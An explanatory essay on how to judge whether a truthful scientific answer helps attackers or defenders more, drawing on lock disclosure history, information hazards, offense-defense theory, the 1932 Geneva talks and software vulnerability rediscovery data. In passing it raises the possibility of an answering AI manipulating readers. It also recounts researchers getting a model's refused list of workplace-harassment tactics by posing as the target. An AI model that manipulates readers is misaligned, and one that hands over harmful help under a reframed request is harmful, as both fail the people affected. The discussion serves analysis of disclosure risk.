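# Judging whether a scientific answer favors offense or defense

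## What the question is and where it comes from

Many true answers to scientific and technical questions help both people who want to cause harm and people who protect against it. For example, an answer explaining how to open a common type of lock without its key can help a burglar get in, but it can also help a building manager learn that the locks are weak and buy better ones. Judging whether the answer favors offense or defense means judging whether the burglar or the manager gains more from it.

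Locksmiths argued about this long before computers. Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, the lockmaker A. C. Hobbs took sixteen days to pick a well-regarded English lock made by the firm of Bramah. The firm replied that the lock was forty years old and that its newer locks used steel in place of iron. Many people thought it wrong to discuss weaknesses in locks publicly. In their 1853 book *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Hobbs and Dodd called this a fallacy. They argued that burglars "know already much more than we can teach them", so silence keeps only honest owners ignorant, while exposure pushes inventors to make better locks. They compared this to reports on how London milk was being watered down, which taught buyers about a trick the milkmen already knew.

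The argument holds only if attackers already have the knowledge and defenders can do something useful with it. Neither condition is true of every lock, and Hobbs was not a neutral judge, since he had recently introduced locks of his own.

A century and a half later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key to a whole building. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) describes how he first told locksmiths, police and security specialists in private, then went public once he saw signs that the details were circulating underground. By then, he thought, a general warning would do more good than harm, but he admitted that owners had no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. His case therefore seemed to support only one of the two claims of 1853. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific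 Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that some locksmiths called him irresponsible.

### An AI system that only answers questions

Blaze had months to think about one finding, but an AI system that takes questions from the public faces the same problem repeatedly and has to decide immediately each time.

An answerer (the older literature says "oracle") is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Researchers proposed the design as a safety measure, because a system that cannot move money or run machines has fewer ways to do damage. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote about it in 2012. The design's weakness is that even a perfectly confined system "can affect the world through its answers", as Armstrong and O'Rourke write in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

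Part of the worry is that a system that answers questions might have goals of its own and choose its words to manipulate the reader. Even without such goals, its honest answers could help someone do harm, such as a burglar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that answers from such systems inform the decisions of users, who act in the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how probable a statement is, and whose training gives it no stake in the effects of its estimates. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in its own right. They leave misuse of an honest predictor by people with bad aims outside the scope of the proof.

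A layer of code around the predictor can give an answer, withhold it, or check it first. The check takes the log-odds of a specified harm if the system answers and subtracts the log-odds if it stays silent. The code withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p.) Suppose the chance of a harmful event is 1% if the system stays silent and 1.2% if it answers. The difference is about +0.18. If the answer instead helps defenders more than attackers and the chance falls to 0.8%, the difference is about −0.23, and the answer passes at any threshold of zero or above. The hard part is estimating the chance of harm if the system answers, which means judging whether the answer helps attackers or defenders more.

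Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, used an everyday case to test whether an answer can be worded to help only well-meaning people, which might make the judgment unnecessary. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as a worried target and asked what a hostile coworker might try, it gave a list with examples, which a hostile coworker could use just as well. They then asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. The model replied that no such answer exists, and offered advice written from the target's side, such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager.

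To find out whether the difficulty goes deeper than one chatbot, they modeled it as a game between a defender and an attacker whose interests are strictly opposed. An AI gives advice that both can read. The attacker is at least as good at calculating as the defender. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the following cannot all be true:

- the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy;
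- in at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his;
- the advice is the same whoever asks.

The proof uses the fact that, in these games, anyone who has one side's best strategy can calculate the other side's with much less effort. Advice good enough for the defender is therefore good enough for the attacker too.

This limit is real, but we can't tell much from it about which side gains more. If both sides play their best strategies, the defender gets what game theorists call the value of the game, which may be better or worse than what she got when both played badly. In another of their examples, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. If neither knows where it is, each can expect half. If only the defender knows, she can expect three quarters. If both know, each gets half again, so telling both players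 the truth leaves the defender no better or worse off than telling neither. In another game, they show that the AI can help the defender, and not the attacker, by revealing part of the truth, while revealing all of it fails. So careful wording sometimes works, but someone still has to judge when.

### True information that can do harm

The general name for this danger is "information hazard." Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside false information, though it also does harm. He distinguishes many kinds of hazard, three of which matter most when answering a scientific question.

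A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon or, for the lock, the exact shape of one building's master key. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can fill them in. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and he adds that merely showing something is possible can prompt others to work on it. The mere fact that an ordinary key can be used to work out the master key is a mild idea hazard.

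An attention hazard, the easiest of these to miss, arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. A person looking for a way to do harm has an enormous number of options, most of them poor, and pointing out the good ones saves him the search. Blaze's correspondents told him that methods like his had long been folklore among locksmiths and in the underground, but his notice reached many people who would never have heard of them. An answerer that repeats only published facts can also create this hazard by sorting them by usefulness, so "it is all on the internet anyway" is a weaker defense than it sounds.

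Refusing to answer a question can also be hazardous, because the refusal may hint that the information is valuable. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire in this way, when an adversary notices the attempt and infers the idea's value.

However, calling something an information hazard doesn't tell us whether it favors offense or defense. Bostrom lists the harms information can do and deliberately does not weigh them against its benefits. The answer about the lock is an information hazard whether owners or burglars gain more from it.

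### From the study of war to a single answer

The habit of weighing offense against defense comes from the study of war. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an online essay from The Course Correct, lists a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis among the canonical texts. Jervis held that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He also asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. He treated timing as a separate question, which is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait for an attack. Having to spend more on defense than a rival spends on attack feeds arms races, while an advantage in striking first makes a crisis more likely to turn into a war.

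Experts have badly misjudged whether offense or defense has the advantage, even in their own field and with a great deal at stake. Bismarck's wars were quick and decisive, and European statesmen concluded that the next war would also favor the attacker. They sought permanent allies in advance and raised their arms budgets. The war that came in 1914 turned into a stalemate in which defense dominated.

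Researchers later applied the idea to other kinds of conflict. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of how AI affects less protected organizations, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied it to cybersecurity in 2019 and asked what happens as both sides invest more. A year later, Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to individual pieces of knowledge. They defined the balance of a piece of knowledge as "the relative benefit the knowledge offers to those attacking and defending" in an existing context. That benefit depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether defenders have a workable fix.

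Shevlane and Dafoe used this form of the concept to explain why publishing favors defense in some fields and offense in others. Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders, because a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. But much misuse of AI exploits ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can send out a fix for those. Shevlane and Dafoe complained that AI researchers had adopted the optimistic conclusion from computer security without checking whether the reasons for it also applied to AI.

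Differential technology development is one policy that relies on judgments of this sort. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, describe it as changing the relative timing of innovations so that technologies that reduce a risk arrive before those that increase it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of vaccines, which could have spared the Americas massive epidemics if they had come before long sea voyages.

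### Three questions that people run together

Much confusion about offense and defense comes from treating different questions as one.

Even whether a field favors attackers before anyone gives a scientific answer is hard to settle. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that defenders in cyberspace far outnumber attackers, that they share news of each new attack, often automatically, and that their numbers create a large market for protective tools. Others have taken the same heavy spending on defense as a sign that attackers are ahead.

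Judging an answer means deciding whether it shifts the field toward offense or defense, which is a separate question from which side the field already favors. The Course Correct's essay measures the balance as the cost of attack divided by the cost of defense, so a higher number is better for defenders. In an invented example, breaking in costs a burglar $100 worth of effort and adequate protection costs an owner $300, so the ratio is 0.33, well in the burglar's favor. If an answer then cuts the burglar's cost to $90 and the owner's to $200, the ratio rises to 0.45. That answer favors owners, even though the field still favors burglars.

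The opposite can happen too. If an answer cuts the burglar's cost from $300 to $200 and the owner's from $100 to $90, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.2. The answer favors burglars, even though owners remain comfortably ahead.

The overall balance between offense and defense in a field is poor evidence about which side a single answer helps. People who work on biosecurity often say that biology currently favors attackers. Even if they are right, an answer about how to notice an outbreak sooner would not necessarily help attackers more. Similarly, publishing software flaws has a good record, but that doesn't mean every disclosure about computers is safe.

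A shift between offense and defense is also specific to a particular conflict. The Course Correct describes three fictional countries. One builds strong walls against a neighbor, and they work as intended. But a third country, also an enemy, has long held a contagious weapon that it has not used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear and so help the third country attack. Classing walls simply as a defensive technology would miss this effect.

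Whether the answer is good overall is an even wider question. Aircraft made bombing from the air possible, but few people would judge aviation by that alone. Shevlane and Dafoe list benefits of publishing science that their framework leaves out, including economic growth, better quality of life and more civilian control over research. Cures also belong on that list, at least for diseases that nobody is trying to spread. The framework leaves out some harms too, such as unemployment or military instability that a technology causes without anyone misusing it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the security judgment "one input" to a decision about publishing, and accept that knowledge may still be worth sharing for its other benefits even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

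## Fixing what is being compared

A shift between offense and defense is specific to one conflict, so the first step in judging an answer is to say whose offense and whose defense are being compared. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) make this point about conflict in general, defining a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They think it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. They note that most talk of how "the" balance has moved through history is about how easily European states could take territory from one another.

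To judge one answer, someone has to settle six things:

- who the attacker is;
- who the defender is;
- what the attacker is trying to do;
- the period over which gains count;
- the form of the answer, which may be a general principle, a method, a set of data or a finished tool;
- what will happen if the answerer says nothing.

In an invented example, someone asks in July whether frost makes bicycle locks easier to break. The answerer replies that locks of one popular make turn brittle in a hard frost and break when knocked. The attackers are casual thieves in one town who carry no tools, and each wants one particular bicycle. The defenders are the people who own that make of lock. If the answerer withholds this information, the thieves will discover the fault on their own in the first cold week, and most owners will learn of it only after their bicycles are stolen.

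On these terms, the answer favors the owners, who have months to buy a different lock. The table changes one of the six items at a time.

| What to fix | First version | Changed to | Who gains more now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Thieves without tools | A gang with powered cutters | Neither: the gang can open the new lock too |
| Defender | Owners who can buy another lock | A hire scheme that cannot replace its locks for two years | Thieves |
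| Aim | One particular bicycle | Any bicycle | Hardly anyone: thefts move to owners who missed the news |
| Period | July until spring | The first cold night and the six days after it | Thieves, who can act that night |
| Form | A statement about one make of lock | A map of the streets where people use that make | Thieves |
| Silence | Thieves find out anyway | Nobody would ever have noticed | Thieves |

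Many other changes, such as moving the story to a different town, would make no difference. But nobody can check a judge's verdict until the judge has specified all six.

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because owners who learn about a fault can fix it and so seem to gain. If no thief would ever have found the fault, the fix protects them only from a danger that the answer itself created. Owners gain in the first version only because thieves were about to find the fault anyway.

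The row about the aim shows that the verdict may depend on whether "the defender" means one person or everyone in the same position. An owner who changes her lock is better off, but the owners as a group may lose just as many bicycles as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly distinguish the balance for a particular pair, such as England and France, from the balance for a typical pair within a larger system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. An answerer that doesn't know who is asking usually has to judge the typical pair.

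### Putting the balance into numbers

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the relationship between effort and result as

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests and S is how far the attack succeeds. E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. They call F a contest success function, a term they borrow from economists who study competition.

S can be the area of land an army takes, the economic value of that land, or a plain yes or no. The investments can be money, forces, or the loss of wellbeing that each side accepts. That loss often matters most for strategy, but money is much easier to count.

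F describes every possible combination of efforts, which is more detail than most judges want. Garfinkel and Dafoe offer two ways to reduce it to a single figure.

The ratio-for-success starts from a level of success, S*, that the attacker wants. It is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches that level:

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A larger figure means an easier attack, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from The Course Correct's ratio of attack cost to defense cost.

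Success-from-a-ratio starts from the spending. If the defender spends R* times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect

success-from-a-ratio = F(D / R*, D)

Suppose an owner spends D = 40 dollars protecting a bicycle and a thief spends A dollars trying to steal it. If the answerer stays silent, the thief must buy a $20 cutter before he has any chance, and after that each of his dollars counts as much as each of hers. For A above 20, his chance of getting the bicycle is (A − 20) / (A − 20 + D). If the answerer instead explains how locks fail in general, the thief learns to manage without the cutter, and the owner learns which locks are worth their price, so each of her dollars counts double. His chance becomes A / (A + 2D).

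| | If the answerer is silent | If it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's spending for a one-in-five chance | $30 (ratio-for-success 1.33) | $20 (ratio-for-success 2) |
| Thief's spending for an even chance | $60 (ratio-for-success 0.67) | $80 (ratio-for-success 0.5) |
| Thief's chance if he spends half what the owner does | 0% | 20% |
| Thief's chance if he spends the same | 33% | 33% |
| Thief's chance if he spends twice as much | 60% | 50% |

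So the same answer, with the same thief and owner, helps the thief if he spends little and moves on, but hurts him if he is determined to have this bicycle. If the thief and the owner spend equally, it makes no difference. "To steal a bicycle" described the aim too loosely. A judge also needs to say how good a chance of success the thief requires, or how much he is prepared to spend.

Older definitions hide this choice. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of attacker to defender investment that the attacker needs to win. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the same ratio at every scale, so that $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. In the bicycle example, the assumption is true after the answerer has answered, since an even chance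 always costs the thief twice what the owner spends. It is false before then because the cutter costs the same whichever lock the owner buys. The thief needs $60 against a $40 lock (1.5:1) but $100 against an $80 lock (1.25:1).

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio can change with the defender's spending, so it avoids Lynn-Jones's assumption, although they don't point this out.

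All three writers still treat success as all-or-nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is a special case of the ratio-for-success, inverted, with S* set at certain success. The thief in the example never reaches certainty however much he spends, so Glaser and Kaufmann's definition gives no ratio for him. Many real attacks are also uncertain. A cyberattack meant to disrupt a country's infrastructure, for example, will probably succeed only in part, or with a probability short of certainty.

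The formulas for the thief are made up, and for most scientific questions nobody knows F. But even a rough guess at F is useful, because a judge who has to write down A, D and S* will notice when one is missing.

### Sorting weapons at Geneva, 1932

Governments once tried to skip this step and label weapons as offensive. At the League of Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva in April 1932, the British delegation proposed two resolutions (Hansard, 1932). Under the first, the conference would approve "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning whole classes of weapons. Under the second, it would tell expert commissions to identify the weapons that were most offensive in character, most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians.

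On May 31, Hugh Gibson, acting chairman of the American delegation, cabled Washington that the land experts' technical committee had failed even to distinguish tanks from armored cars. An American colonel on the committee blamed politics. The countries defeated in the World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties had denied them. France disliked any restriction on mechanized warfare. Poland and Bulgaria feared losing weapons they might need against the Soviet Union.

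The British proposed counting every armed and armored vehicle over 25 tons as offensive. The French replied that only tanks of about 70 tons should count, because only those could attack permanent fortifications. Gibson added that this seemed to contradict the French position as he knew it, that medium tanks might be offensive but very heavy ones were useful only for defense because they couldn't travel far.

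The naval and air experts also failed to agree. According to the Auckland Star's *No Agreement* (1932), the naval experts' report only set out their differences over capital ships, aircraft carriers and submarines. The air experts had no agreed definition of an offensive aircraft, though the Belgian delegate suggested one based on weight and horsepower. In an exchange that Time printed, a French delegate called Germany's "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, and his German colleague asked about the big ships that had blockaded German ports. They went on to argue about past invasions, with the Frenchman citing 1870 and 1914 and the German suggesting they go back to Napoleon.

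The Americans were not neutral either. They backed limits that a country with two long coasts and a large navy could easily accept. The State Department's *List of Papers*, a summary of that year's cables, includes Washington's agreement to abolish tanks, poison gas and mobile land guns above 155 millimeters. It also includes the War Department's unalterable opposition to any limit on coastal guns, and an instruction to discourage delegates from treating ships and aircraft like land weapons.

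National interest explains much of the failure, but the question was also badly posed. An expert can work out whether a 25-ton tank will break through a modern fortress, or whether it will break through infantry in open country. The British and French figures make sense as answers to different questions like these, but the conference never said which it was asking. If it had tried, the delegates would presumably have fought over the question, because the choice would have largely settled which tanks to ban. In July the conference resolved to limit the weight of tanks but left the figure blank.

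Only the committee on chemical and bacterial weapons reached a unanimous report, and it did so without settling whether gas was specifically offensive. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932) records that all its members agreed that gas threatened civilians, because nobody controls it after its release. But some thought it might serve attack and defense equally well. The committee saw no point in arguing further, because the threat to civilians was reason enough to include gas.

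The committee also observed that chemicals become weapons only through how people use them, so it condemned the use of harmful substances to injure an adversary but not the use of disinfectants or medicines. It likewise judged incendiary projectiles by their use, condemning those meant to start fires but exempting those for use solely against aircraft, because banning these would have given aircraft a considerable advantage. The members could agree once they had, in effect, specified an attacker, a defender and an aim.

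### The critics of the idea

Some political scientists think no usable balance exists. Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found writers using the term for the ease of taking territory, the ratio of forces an attacker needs, the nature of particular weapons and the advantage of striking first. He judged the concept too vague to be useful for theory. Keir Lieber later examined railways, modern artillery and rifles, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found little evidence that a technology's supposed advantage for attack or defense explained how wars turned out or when leaders chose to fight. Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their weapons matters most. Troops who spread out, use cover and coordinate different arms can advance against firepower that would destroy troops who don't.

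Even defenders of the theory supply evidence for Biddle's point. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. One of his examples is Stalin's decision in 1939–41 to move most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions and into newly seized territory. The move changed the balance in both directions without any new invention, leaving the army better placed to attack Germany and much easier for Germany to attack.

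Van Evera counts military technology, doctrine, deployments, geography, political order and alliances as parts of the balance. That is realistic, but with so many factors the balance is hard to judge before a war has settled it. He thinks it is almost never easier to conquer than to defend, so when he calls a period "offense dominant" he means only that attack was easier than usual.

People also misjudged the balance between offense and defense before 1914. Van Evera himself writes that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real". In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army, saying the war would be settled before France could mobilize its reservists, which would take three to four weeks. When war came, machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever the enemy attacked. Railways also helped defenders,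 who could bring up reinforcements on their own lines faster than invaders could advance over foreign track.

Most of these objections apply to a balance attributed to an era or a type of weapon. Levy's objection loses most of its force when a judge says which meaning of the balance is intended. Biddle's is better read as a requirement that the description of the attacker and the defender include how they will behave. In the bicycle example, the verdict depended largely on the thieves' lack of tools. A balance specified this narrowly can withstand the objections, but it applies to few cases, and a judge can't simply carry a verdict about one lock over to the next.

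Joffre's mistake is harder to explain away, because he was an expert and his question was very narrow. It covered one country, one likely enemy and the first few weeks of one war. A precise question lets other people find out that a judge was wrong, but it won't prevent the mistake.

### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, gives a more optimistic reason to doubt that verdicts matter. He notes that the worldwide rate of war deaths per person varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and in his view neither hackers nor their opponents have gained a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of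 magnitude with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance between offense and defense is stable because nearly everyone has to both attack and defend. An invader must defend the territory he takes, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore change little between rivals who do both. If he is right, someone answering a scientific question has less to worry about, since a single answer is unlikely to shift a balance that has stayed stable through centuries of invention.

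Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance is a feature of a pair of states and the territory between them. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy and longer wars when defense is easy, and both would push deaths up. The First World War killed so many people partly because neither side could break through. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a death rate measures neither the attacker's success nor what either side invested, so it could stay flat while F changed a lot.

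O'Keefe suggested looking at territory, where the long-run trend is striking. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. He also pointed out that an average over centuries is no comfort to a people conquered during a short period when attack was easy. The row about the period in the bicycle table raises the same issue. If thieves have an advantage for one winter, some owners will lose their bicycles, even though that advantage will not appear in a graph of six centuries.

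Readers of the original essay criticized its explanation as well as its measure. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok, named technologies that historians usually credit with shifting the balance, such as castles, cannon and the machine gun, and said the argument had to deal with them. Wei Dai observed that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender, so the essay's reason for stability doesn't apply to him. Another commenter, who writes as Marcel D, thought the balance between states could stay level while the damage one person can do rises steeply.

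O'Keefe is right about the measure, and Wei Dai's point limits the explanation to attackers who have something of their own to protect. Tabarrok's evidence still has some value. People have often expected a new technology to overturn the balance between states, and his figures, though they vary, show little sign of such upheaval. Anyone who predicts one should have to give reasons specific to the case. But death rates from wars between states offer very little guidance either way about an answer that might help a lone attacker.

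## Estimating what attackers and defenders each gain

Judging a single answer requires estimating directly what it gives attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe split that estimate into smaller ones, with a separate list for each side.

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted open-source software with military affairs. Flaws in public code are hard to keep secret, and news of one prompts programmers to fix it, whereas an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little from outsiders. In 2010 Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel considered governments that hold information terrorists might want, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear power plants. They concluded that the effect of publishing depends on how likely the terrorists are to know it already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix other weaknesses.

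### What an attacker gains

An answer gives an attacker nothing if he would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. He might discover it himself or learn it from another attacker. So it isn't enough to ask whether a typical burglar could work out how to make a master key, because if one burglar can, and burglars talk to each other, many of them will soon know how.

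The attacker also has to come across the knowledge, pay attention to it, understand it and apply it. Few burglars read academic journals, for example. An answerer replies to whoever asks, in words they can follow, so this barrier is much lower for its answers than for the publications Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

An attacker who understands a scientific answer may still not be able to do much with it. Sufficiency is how much of what he needs to cause harm the answer provides. Some research contains everything he would need, while some is useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Missing information is a weaker protection when the attacker can simply ask for it next.

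Transferability is how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge to attack, or the reverse. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to give the detector to everyone. Software fixes can also help attackers. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, points out that language models make it easier to build an attack by studying a fix.

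These factors mean an answer helps some attackers much more than others. If an answer explains the master-key weakness, a burglar who can't cut a key gains nothing, and a crooked locksmith probably already knew about it. The person who gains most is handy with tools but has never heard of the trick. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which people know enough to apply the knowledge but not enough to have discovered it.

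Who gains from an answer depends on its form. If someone publishes ready-made attack code, even people with very little skill can use it. In AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new insight to help strong groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups more, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps groups that couldn't afford to train their own.

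### What a defender gains

Defenders might also have learned the same thing without the answer, and they still have to understand and apply it. Sometimes an answer warns them of a danger without offering a solution. Such a warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and very little when there is one danger that everybody already worries about.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a solution after a problem is disclosed. The number may be close to zero. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software for flaws sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. The email brought no new people to help fix them. The maintainers judged that 41 pointed to real problems, though only five were serious enough to count as vulnerabilities. Eleven were still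 waiting for a fix when the lead maintainer described this in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and he had already written that the team was overloaded.

A solution may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to how the system works or whether a small change would remove it. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.

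Then the fix has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change its code once for everybody, while a new lock has to be installed one door at a time. How quickly people adopt a fix matters enough to need separate treatment.

The amount of damage at stake multiplies the advantage either side gains. The same flaw may favor the same side in Facebook and in a much smaller website, but a wrong decision about Facebook does far more harm.

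### Three cases

Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields, and three of them show how differently the factors can combine.

| | Software flaw | Master-key weakness | Uranium enrichment, 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a good defense exist? | Yes, often within weeks | Only giving up master keys | No |
| How does it spread? | Often by automatic update | By hand, building by building | There is nothing to spread |
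| Does knowing the attack help defenders? | Yes, programmers need it to write the fix | Partly, since owners learn what they are risking | Hardly at all |

The factors mostly favor publishing software flaws, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw themselves, since that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

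Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone in the 1960s deciding whether to publish research on uranium enrichment. Publication would have made countries such as India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities, but no more able to protect their own. Defenders would benefit from knowing the size of the explosions and the danger of fallout, but they can learn that without learning how to make a bomb. So knowledge that is equally useful to both countries for building weapons still favors attack. Shevlane and Dafoe add in a footnote that nuclear weapons can deter an attacker through the threat of retaliation. A judge who counts deterrence as defense could therefore reach a less one-sided verdict, which is another reason to define defense at the start.

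The master-key case is harder. The signs that Blaze's method was already circulating are a reason to publish, but the lack of a simple fix is a reason not to. The list of factors has no weights, so a judge needs at least rough numbers to decide between the two reasons.

### How often people find the same flaw

It is hard to guess whether an attacker would have found something anyway, but for software flaws researchers have tried to measure it.

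In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know and defenders haven't yet found or fixed. They estimated that after a year other people have discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. At a steady 5.7% a year it would have reached about 56% after 14 years, so the rate apparently falls over time, perhaps because people find the easy flaws first.

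The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could calculate such a rate from this data. Ablon and Bogart would have needed to see every flaw that every group had found, and groups that collect zero-days don't publish lists. The objection is a good one, so the 5.7% is at best a minimum for the flaws they studied.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. These figures were revised after Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the first version. They are not yearly rates, so they aren't directly comparable with RAND's. Anyone building a stockpile also probably prefers flaws that others are unlikely to find, which may explain part of the gap.

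Both studies came before AI tools were good at finding flaws. In 2026 several maintainers of widely used software reported far more collisions. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote in a comment reprinted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Every day, different people were also reporting the same flaw, "something that never happened before". Another kernel maintainer, Greg KH (2026), wrote that duplicates from different groups were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall estimated that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws more than once.

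The Linux kernel's documentation page *Security bugs* says that anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at about the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called these flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

A third is well above 12.7%, so AI has probably raised the rate. But Bagnall was giving an impression of one project, not a count, and some of the increase may come from more people looking, whatever tools they use. All these duplicates also come from people who report flaws, so the figures leave out attackers who find one and keep quiet.

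Controlled tests give a better idea of which flaws a second person would find. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten cheap models to find 95 flaws that the AI system of their company, AISLE, had already found in eight software projects. They told each model which files to examine but nothing about the flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. On average, a single attempt found only about two thirds of what the same model found in four, so two people who each use the same tool once will often find different flaws. The flaws that every model missed were mostly in C code.

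Telling the models where to look made the task much easier than a real search, but people around the world make far more than four attempts. A judge could apply Simecek and colleagues' method to a particular case by putting the same question to AI systems that are already public and seeing whether they reach the answer. This won't reveal what attackers know, but it is better than guessing.

### A worked estimate

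Suppose a company has sold 100,000 garage-door openers with a software flaw that lets a stranger open the door, and someone asks an answerer how secure they are. The attackers are burglars, the defenders are all the owners taken together, and the estimate covers one year. A truthful answer would describe the flaw in general terms, and both burglars and the manufacturer would hear of it. If the answerer stays silent, neither the owners nor the manufacturer will learn of the flaw that year.

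The judge makes four estimates:

- If burglars find the flaw themselves and nobody repairs it, they will commit 400 extra burglaries in the year (H = 400).
- There is a 30% chance that they will find it without the answer (p = 0.3).
- If they learn of it only from the answer, they will commit half as many, because some won't manage to exploit it (u = 0.5).
- The manufacturer can repair three quarters of the openers over the internet before burglars act. The rest have no connection (f = 0.75).

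If the burglars would have found the flaw anyway, the answer does no harm and prevents three quarters of the 400 burglaries, or 300. There is a 30% chance that they would have found it, so the expected number prevented is 90.

If they would not have found it, the answer does only harm. It would lead to half of 400 burglaries, or 200, and the repairs would stop three quarters of those, leaving 50. There is a 70% chance that they would not have found it, so the expected number of added burglaries is 35.

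harm prevented = p × f × H = 0.3 × 0.75 × 400 = 90

harm added = (1 − p) × u × (1 − f) × H = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 400 = 35

The answer therefore favors the owners by 55 burglaries. The next step is to change one estimate at a time and see whether the answer still favors them.

An error in the 400 can't reverse the result, because that figure multiplies both sides. An error in the estimate that only half the burglaries would follow from the answer can't reverse it either, because even if burglars could use the answer as well as their own discovery, it would add 70 burglaries and prevent 90. The repair rate would have to fall below 54% to reverse the result, and the judge can be fairly confident about that rate because the manufacturer knows how many openers have a connection.

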